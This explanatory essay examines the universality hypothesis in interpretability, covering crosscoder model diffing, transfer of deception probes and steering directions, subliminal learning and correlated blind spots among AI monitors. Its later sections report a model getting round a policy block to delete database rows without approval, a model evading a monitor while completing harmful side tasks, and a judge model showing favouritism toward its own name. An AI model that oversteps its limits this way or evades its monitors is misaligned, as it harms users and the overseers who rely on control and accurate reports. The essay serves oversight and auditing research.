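Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, call universality a "fundamental premise" of the field. They first write that mechanisms found in one model may not be entirely arbitrary. Two sentences later, they state the hypothesis more strongly, saying that similar networks trained on similar data "will naturally form" similar circuits. They add that without it, efforts to understand language models would be "practically doomed to failure".

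This is much stronger than the position of Olah and colleagues, who expected the study of circuits to continue even if the answer was no. Also, the importance of a premise is not evidence that it is true.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, are more cautious. They write that models trained on similar tasks "tend to" develop similar representations or algorithms, to a degree that depends on size, architecture and data. They consider weak universality supported and strong universality "less supported", partly because recent studies found that similarity measures give fragile results.

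However, Barez and colleagues define these terms differently from Chughtai and colleagues. In their weak form, models converge on algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, and in the strong form, the models' internal representations converge too.

The conclusion can depend on which definitions are used. Zhong and colleagues argued that their Clock and Pizza networks both place numbers on circles but combine them by different methods. If so, the networks share a representation but not an algorithm, which is evidence for the strong form and against the weak one by the definitions of Barez and colleagues. By the definitions of Chughtai and colleagues, no result can support the strong form and count against the weak one, because networks that all learn the same features and circuits also draw on a common family of solutions.

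*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) separately discusses the Platonic hypothesis, the Aristotelian hypothesis and a "Universal Representation Hypothesis". The third is that features shared by independently trained networks are especially likely to match human brain responses. The paper also points out that two models might converge on the same distinction even if humans have no concept for it, so a universal feature need not be one that people can understand.

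None of these three discussions of universality refers to critical phenomena. The paper that does use the physicists' concept is by Greenspan and colleagues, who treat the connection as an open question and ask how far universality classes "meaningfully constrain or describe" a model's behaviour. In 2025, Ziyin and colleagues had also drawn on physics, specifically thermodynamics.

Wording can also suggest a link to physics by accident. Immediately after their account of universality, Sawant and Krejčí write that induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences, emerge in a "phase transition", by which they mean a sudden drop in the error during training. Universality classes apply to continuous transitions, and an abrupt change in training does not show that different networks share exponents or features, though a reader who knows the physics might connect the two terms.

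These few papers are not a representative sample, but they show that a reader in 2026 could find the hypothesis treated as a premise, a tendency or an open question, all under the word "universality".

### Whether readers draw too strong a conclusion

The worry that the word misleads people is still only an argument about how they are likely to read it. Researchers could test it by showing two groups the same result, described to one as "universal features" and to the other as "features found in both models", and asking each group to estimate how likely the features are to appear in a third model. A higher estimate from the first group would show that the word affects readers. Asking participants about their background would also show whether physicists react differently.

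A post on the Effective Altruism Forum by Strad, a recent graduate learning about AI safety, shows how one newcomer understands the hypothesis. Strad compares it with the cells and organs that different species share, not with physics. Strad concludes cautiously and does not expect a clear yes or no. But Strad also writes that models for different modalities may be converging in their "reasoning processes", apparently referring to the work of Huh and colleagues, whose experiments measured which inputs had similar activations. The post overstates what the models share, but nothing in it suggests that the physicists' use of the word caused the overstatement.

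Strad also explains strong and weak universality in a third way, in which weakly universal image classifiers all detect cars but build their car detectors from different simpler parts. Strongly universal classifiers share those parts as well. A reader would have to relearn the terms for each of these texts.

### The case for and against the word

Interpretability researchers have good reasons to keep the word "universality". It also has precise but different meanings in computation and probability theory. Even in the philosophy of physics, *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines a universality class as a set of systems that behave similarly despite differences in their physical features, with no mention of exponents. Researchers usually define the hypothesis when they introduce it, and a new name would make the existing literature harder to find. The older term "convergent learning" suggests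 that networks become more alike over time, which a single comparison of finished networks cannot show.

The main argument against the word "universality" is that it suggests more than the evidence supports. In physics, it implies that the agreement is exact in theory, that its mechanism is known, and that there is a complete list of the properties that matter. Because of this list, a physicist who knows the dimension, symmetry and range of forces of a new magnet can usually predict β before anyone measures it. Nobody has a similar list for curve detectors, so we cannot infer from their presence in four image classifiers exactly which other networks will have them.

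The everyday meaning of "universal" may mislead readers more than the physics meaning, because it suggests that there are no exceptions. In physics, universality applies only within a class, and there are many classes. Interpretability researchers could benefit from sorting networks into classes too. For example, the networks that McCracken and colleagues trained fall into two groups, those that learned a few frequencies and those that learned nearly all of them. Identifying these groups is more informative than asking whether the frequencies are universal.

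On balance, "universality hypothesis" is a reasonable name for the general conjecture, while "universal" is a poor description of a result from a few networks. "Shared" or "recurring" is usually more accurate, as long as the sentence also identifies the networks and what they share:

| Typical claim | Clearer wording |
|---|---|
| Curve detectors are universal. | Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. |
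| Language models learn universal features. | In two text-embedding models, about 8% of SAE features had a one-to-one match whose activations correlated at 0.7 or more. |
| AI models are converging on a universal representation of reality. | In the models tested, more capable language models agreed more with vision models about which captioned images were most alike. |

The clearer versions only report observations, whereas a hypothesis has to go beyond the networks researchers have already examined. An example of such a hypothesis would be "Every convolutional network that classifies at least 58% of ImageNet validation images correctly has curve detectors." If researchers agreed on a test for curve detectors, this would be a universal claim in the everyday sense, and one such network without them would refute it.

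## Which interpretability and auditing plans need shared features

Some plans for inspecting AI systems work only if different networks share features. Others need no match at all, because they study one network at a time or look for differences. The plans that rely on sharing also need different things to match:

| Plan | What has to match | Cheap first check |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two models with a crosscoder | Nothing in advance | Retrain with another seed |
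| Training new tools for each model | Nothing, as long as the model does not change afterwards | Repeat a few readings on the released version |
| Studying small models to learn about large ones | The feature or circuit in question, at both sizes | Look for it in a model of intermediate size |
| Reusing feature labels | Single features and what activates them | Use the old labels to predict activations in the new model |
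| Moving a probe or steering direction | One direction, plus a map that preserves it | Try it on known examples in the new model |
| Translating embeddings without paired data | The overall geometry | Translate a few hundred texts whose true embeddings are available |
| Pointing a model at a human concept | The concept and its boundaries | Find cases where the concept and its likely substitutes differ |

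A probe is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum, that reads a property such as deception from a model's activations. Steering means adding a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour.

None of these plans needs strong universality in full, because an auditor usually wants one particular feature in one particular model. That feature may be shared even if only 8% of features match, as in the two embedding models that Peng and colleagues compared, while the feature for deception may not be shared even if 95% match. Weak universality is often too little, since an auditor who knows the family of possible solutions still has to find out which one a model uses.

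### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

A crosscoder is an SAE that researchers train on two or more models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder computes a single list of feature strengths from both sets of activations:

**f** = ReLU(W_A **a**_A + W_B **a**_B + **c**)

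It then rebuilds each model's activations from these strengths, using a separate direction for each feature in each model. If |**d**_A| and |**d**_B| are the lengths of a feature's two directions, the ratio

R = |**d**_A| / (|**d**_A| + |**d**_B|)

is about 0.5 for a shared feature, 1 for a feature exclusive to model A and 0 for one exclusive to model B.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model it was fine-tuned from. The features fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand exclusive to each model. Most of the exclusive features were not immediately interpretable.

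Such a clear grouping can be misleading. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways the original training method makes a shared feature look exclusive to one model. Both come from the method's penalty, which is proportional to each feature's strength times the sum of its two lengths.

They call the first one complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the fine-tuned model's activations and 0.15 to the base model's. If the crosscoder rebuilds these contributions as u and v, it might minimise

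(1 − u)² + (0.15 − v)² + 0.4(u + v)

The best values are u = 0.8 and v = 0. The feature then appears to exist only in the fine-tuned model, although the base model has it too. This penalty removes any contribution below 0.2.

The other artefact is latent decoupling. If a concept has strength 1 in both models, one shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two exclusive features, one for each model, also add 2, so the penalty does not favour the shared one. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features with a cosine similarity of 1.

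To detect both artefacts, the researchers scaled each feature's contribution to best fit the base model's activations, did the same for the chat model, and divided the first scaling factor by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only features failed a test based on such ratios. Most passed when the researchers replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs. Under this rule, duplicates take up two places where a shared feature would take one.

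Even the better crosscoder missed much of the difference between the models. Over whole responses, the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the part it captured. A list of features exclusive to one model therefore leaves out some of the differences between them.

Crosscoders can also overlook exclusive features. Shared features reduce the error for both models rather than just one, so a crosscoder with limited capacity learns them first. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) addressed this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, in what they describe as the first use of crosscoders across architectures. They found a Qwen feature for alignment with the narratives of the Chinese Communist Party and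 a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Steering with either feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

In a second pair of models, the researchers found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a difference they had not known about. But most features in the reserved parts did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The results also varied between runs. The Chinese Communist Party feature appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and more specific political features in two or three. The researchers recommend using the method for screening, then testing whatever it finds further. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts crosscoders to models fine-tuned on a narrow task.

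Jiralerspong and Bricken also warn that "exclusive" describes a representation, not a concept. Llama may well contain information about the Chinese Communist Party's narratives even if, as claimed, its activations contain no direct linear counterpart to the direction in Qwen.

### Training new tools for each model

The safest way to avoid relying on shared features is to train new tools on every model. Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, mostly describe tools of this kind. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE features among the methods Anthropic experimented with. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's methods, the SAE for Claude Mythos Preview came from a snapshot of that model taken during post-training.

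Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) rely on a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models, one that describes an activation in words and one that tries to recover the activation from the description. Both models start as copies of the target model (blog post, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*), and Anthropic trains them on that model's activations (*Natural Language Autoencoders*).

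In both cards, however, the activations came from an early snapshot rather than the released model. Applying the findings to the released model assumes that its representations did not change much during the rest of training. This is a mild form of the universality assumption and probably reasonable, but developers use fine-tuning to try to change a model's behaviour, which may change its representations too. Running some of the same transcripts through the released model would test the assumption with little extra work.

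Anthropic has also compared a model with earlier versions of itself. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on "internals based diffing", and Jiralerspong and Bricken report that this work tracked how evaluation awareness, the recognition that a situation is a test, emerged during training.

New tools have their own weaknesses. For example, the features an SAE learns depend on its random seed. New tools also cost more, so auditors would like to reuse old ones.

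### From small models to large ones

Researchers often study small models because experiments on them take less compute. The results apply to large models if the feature or circuit they studied also exists there and does the same job.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size, then looked for groups of layers that tended to share features. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the later layers another, but the middle layers of the smallest model were separate from those of the two larger ones. The researchers took this as a sign that qualitatively new representations emerge in the middle layers as models grow, though they called the analysis very preliminary. If they are right, small models are a better guide to how large ones process individual words than to their more abstract reasoning, assuming this reasoning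 happens in the middle layers.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used a simple map between two models' activations to carry an SAE from a small model to a larger one, then continued training it there. This could halve the compute needed to train the larger model's SAE. The method does not require a perfect match between the models, because further training can correct features that transferred badly. No such step corrects a conclusion about deception that someone carries over from a small model.

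Researchers who only check whether a circuit from the small model still exists in the large one could miss that a different circuit now produces most of the behaviour. They can first test the circuit in a model of intermediate size. If it explains 90% of a behaviour in a model with one billion parameters but 50% in one with three billion, there is little reason to rely on it at a hundred billion.

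### Reusing feature labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may have a hundred thousand features or more, so auditors would benefit from labelling them once and reusing the labels on later models. This requires individual features in the later models to match the labelled ones and respond to the same things.

The plan is most promising for different versions of one model. Lindsey and colleagues cite work by Kissane and others showing that SAEs from a base model largely transfer to its fine-tuned versions. When they compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, almost all the shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation between the directions was very low or negative. They suspected that the fine-tuned model used these concepts in a new way. Labels from the base model could then be misleading for the features that fine-tuning had changed.

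If the two embedding models are typical, most labels from one model would have no counterpart in an unrelated model. Barez and colleagues also list transferability beyond transformers as an open problem in the field.

An auditor can check reused labels by asking a language model to predict from each label which passages will activate the feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken's newly written labels scored about 88% on a test of this kind. Old labels that score 85% on a new model are probably still useful, but the auditor should discard them, even if they sound sensible, if they score 55% on a test where guessing would give 50%.

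### Moving probes and steering directions

Jiralerspong and Bricken transferred steering directions for "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" behaviour from Llama to Qwen. They had derived the Llama directions without using the crosscoder. For each one, they picked the shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged their Qwen directions, giving more weight to the more similar features. The resulting sycophantic direction made Qwen flatter users in much the same way as Llama.

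This is good evidence that some directions can transfer between architectures. No single crosscoder feature had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the three Llama directions, so the method did more than pick out an existing feature. But the evidence for sycophancy is only that the replies were similar, which does not show whether a direction derived from Qwen itself would have worked better. Chen and colleagues reported that probes and steering directions transferred well with their simpler map.

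A steering direction that fails to transfer is usually easy to spot, because the model's behaviour does not change as expected. But if a probe fails to transfer, it may never fire, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the problem it was meant to detect is absent.

### When a transferred probe finds nothing

Suppose an auditor trains a deception probe on model A. It catches 90% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The auditor then fits a linear map from model B's activations to A's, using ordinary text, and applies the probe to B's activations after the map has converted them. It flags nothing. Before treating this as evidence that B is honest, the auditor needs several comparisons:

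- **Known deception in B.** The auditor can instruct B to hide facts that it demonstrably knows, and count how many of these replies the transferred probe catches.
- **Known honesty in B.** Scores may be higher or lower in B than in A, so the auditor has to reset the threshold on honest replies.
- **A new probe.** Training a probe directly on B, and testing it on replies it has not seen, shows whether B's activations contain the information at all.
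- **A meaningless probe.** A probe that the auditor trains on A with shuffled labels and moves in the same way should do no better than chance.
- **Other kinds of deception.** Lies that B tells on instruction may look different inside the model from lies that it tells unprompted, so the auditor should set aside at least one kind for testing.

The first and third comparisons are most informative together:

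| Transferred probe on known deception | New probe on B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 88% | Catches 90% | The transfer works for this kind of deception |
| Catches 5% | Catches 90% | B represents deception, but the map misses it |
| Catches 5% | Catches 5% | B represents deception in another form or not at all, or the examples are poor |

The map can miss a feature even if B represents it exactly as A does. Suppose the deception feature is active in one ordinary text in 10,000, with a strength of 3, so its variance is about 0.0009. A common way of fitting a map adds a penalty λ on large coefficients. In the simplest case, this multiplies the signal along a direction with variance v by

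v / (v + λ)

With λ = 0.01, the map keeps 99% of a direction whose variance is 1, but only 8% of the deception feature. A strength of 3 becomes 0.25, so a probe with a threshold of 1.5 never fires. The map's average error would still be very low, because such a rare feature contributes almost nothing to it. If one text in ten involved deception, the feature's variance would be 0.81 and the map would keep 99% of it.

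The usefulness of an unflagged transcript depends on the probe's catch rate in B. Suppose 20% of transcripts of a certain type are deceptive, and the probe flags 1% of honest ones. If the probe catches 90% of deceptive transcripts in B, an unflagged transcript has a 2.5% chance of being deceptive. If it catches only 10%, that chance is 18.5%, barely below the original 20%, so the absence of a flag is nearly useless as evidence of honesty.

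An auditor with enough examples to train a good probe on model B may not need one transferred from model A. Transferring a probe is most useful when certain examples exist only for A, for instance because researchers deliberately trained A to deceive. But the auditor then cannot fully test whether the transferred probe detects the kind of deception that matters most in B.

### Translating embeddings without paired data

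In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated text embeddings from one model to another without knowing which embeddings belonged to the same text. Their method learns a translation whose outputs look like the second model's real embeddings, preserve the similarities between texts, and match the original embeddings when translated back. At best, the translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true embeddings.

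Translating between two models this way requires their overall geometries to be similar, but their individual features don't have to match. The geometry must also be irregular enough to allow only one good match. If both models place the four seasons evenly around a circle, a quarter turn can line up the two sets of points while pairing winter with spring, so the translation would look perfect even though every pair was wrong. Real texts are less regular, partly because some topics are much more common than others.

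The result is strong evidence that the text-embedding models tested share a geometry. It is weaker evidence about the internal representations of chat models, because embedding models are all trained to place similar texts close together. It also means that someone who steals a database of embeddings might be able to translate them into a familiar model's space and recover information about the original texts.

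A failed translation can still produce realistic embeddings, so realism is a poor test. A better test is to embed 500 texts with both models and check how often a translated embedding is closest to the other model's embedding of the same text. Guessing would be right 0.2% of the time.

### Proposals that rely on human concepts

Some alignment proposals assume that any capable model will contain certain human concepts. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget The Search* (2022), John Wentworth suggests finding a model's internal representation of a suitable target, such as human values or following instructions, and pointing the model's search process at it. The proposal depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis.

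Most other plans compare one network with another, but this one needs a model to match people, so agreement between language models gives it only limited support. The match also has to hold in unusual situations, because a system that competently pursues a target will look for unusual ways to achieve it.

A model may also have the right concept and apply it wrongly. In one of Anthropic's tests, a policy block stopped Claude Opus 5 from deleting rows in a database, and the model used a workaround. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder suggested that the model believed the user had approved this, although the transcript contained no approval. The descriptions may be inaccurate, but if they are right, directing the model towards "what the user has approved" would not have prevented the deletion.

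A direction that seems to represent a concept might pass ordinary tests and fail only later. Before relying on a direction for honesty, for example, researchers could test it on honest replies that a grader dislikes and dishonest replies that the grader likes. If the direction tracks the grader's approval in these replies, it is a proxy for honesty.

### Traits that pass only between related models

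In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that models can pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to those traits. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model, built from the same base model, on those numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

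The mathematics explains why the starting weights matter. Suppose the student starts with weights **w**, and the teacher's weights are **w** + **t**, where **t** is small. For any input, their outputs differ by about J**t**, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes a small training step of size η towards the teacher's output, its weights change by

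ηJᵀJ**t**

The dot product of this change with **t** is η|J**t**|², which is never negative, so to a first approximation the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix of derivatives, so the dot product can be positive or negative.

Unrelated models may still share a feature for owls, but the feature's incidental connection to certain numbers depends on each model's weights. The result is evidence against assuming that two models' features match in every respect because they respond to the same inputs. A developer who trains a model on data from a closely related model also cannot rely on filtering out suspicious content. Using data from an unrelated model would largely avoid this problem.

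### Shared blind spots

Similarity between models makes it easier to reuse interpretability tools, but it can weaken oversight when one model checks another. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, 1% of harmful actions get past both, but if the second monitor misses half of what the first misses, 5% do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even if they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. Shared mistakes are enough to cause trouble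 for oversight, but neither result shows that the models share internal features, because different features can lead to the same mistake.

The concern applies to current audits. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* argues that agreement between evaluators from the same model family may reflect shared assumptions. In the September 2026 card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 graded the same bad behaviour 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude was responsible. This bias is small, but the test measures favouritism towards a name and would not detect a mistake that both models fail to recognise.

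The same card describes tests in which Mythos 5.1 had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8. In one set of tests, it succeeded about 13% of the time with extended thinking and 22% without. Shared blind spots might have contributed to these successes, but so might a weak monitor or a skilful attacker.

Running the saved transcripts through a monitor from another developer would help distinguish these explanations. If two monitors each miss 40 of 200 harmful attempts and their errors are independent, both would miss about 8 of the same attempts. A much larger overlap could mean that the monitors share blind spots or that some attempts are hard for any monitor to detect. If two Claude monitors miss 30 of the same attempts, but a Claude monitor and the outside monitor miss only 12 of the same attempts, difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the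 larger overlap, and the outside monitor is the more useful second check.
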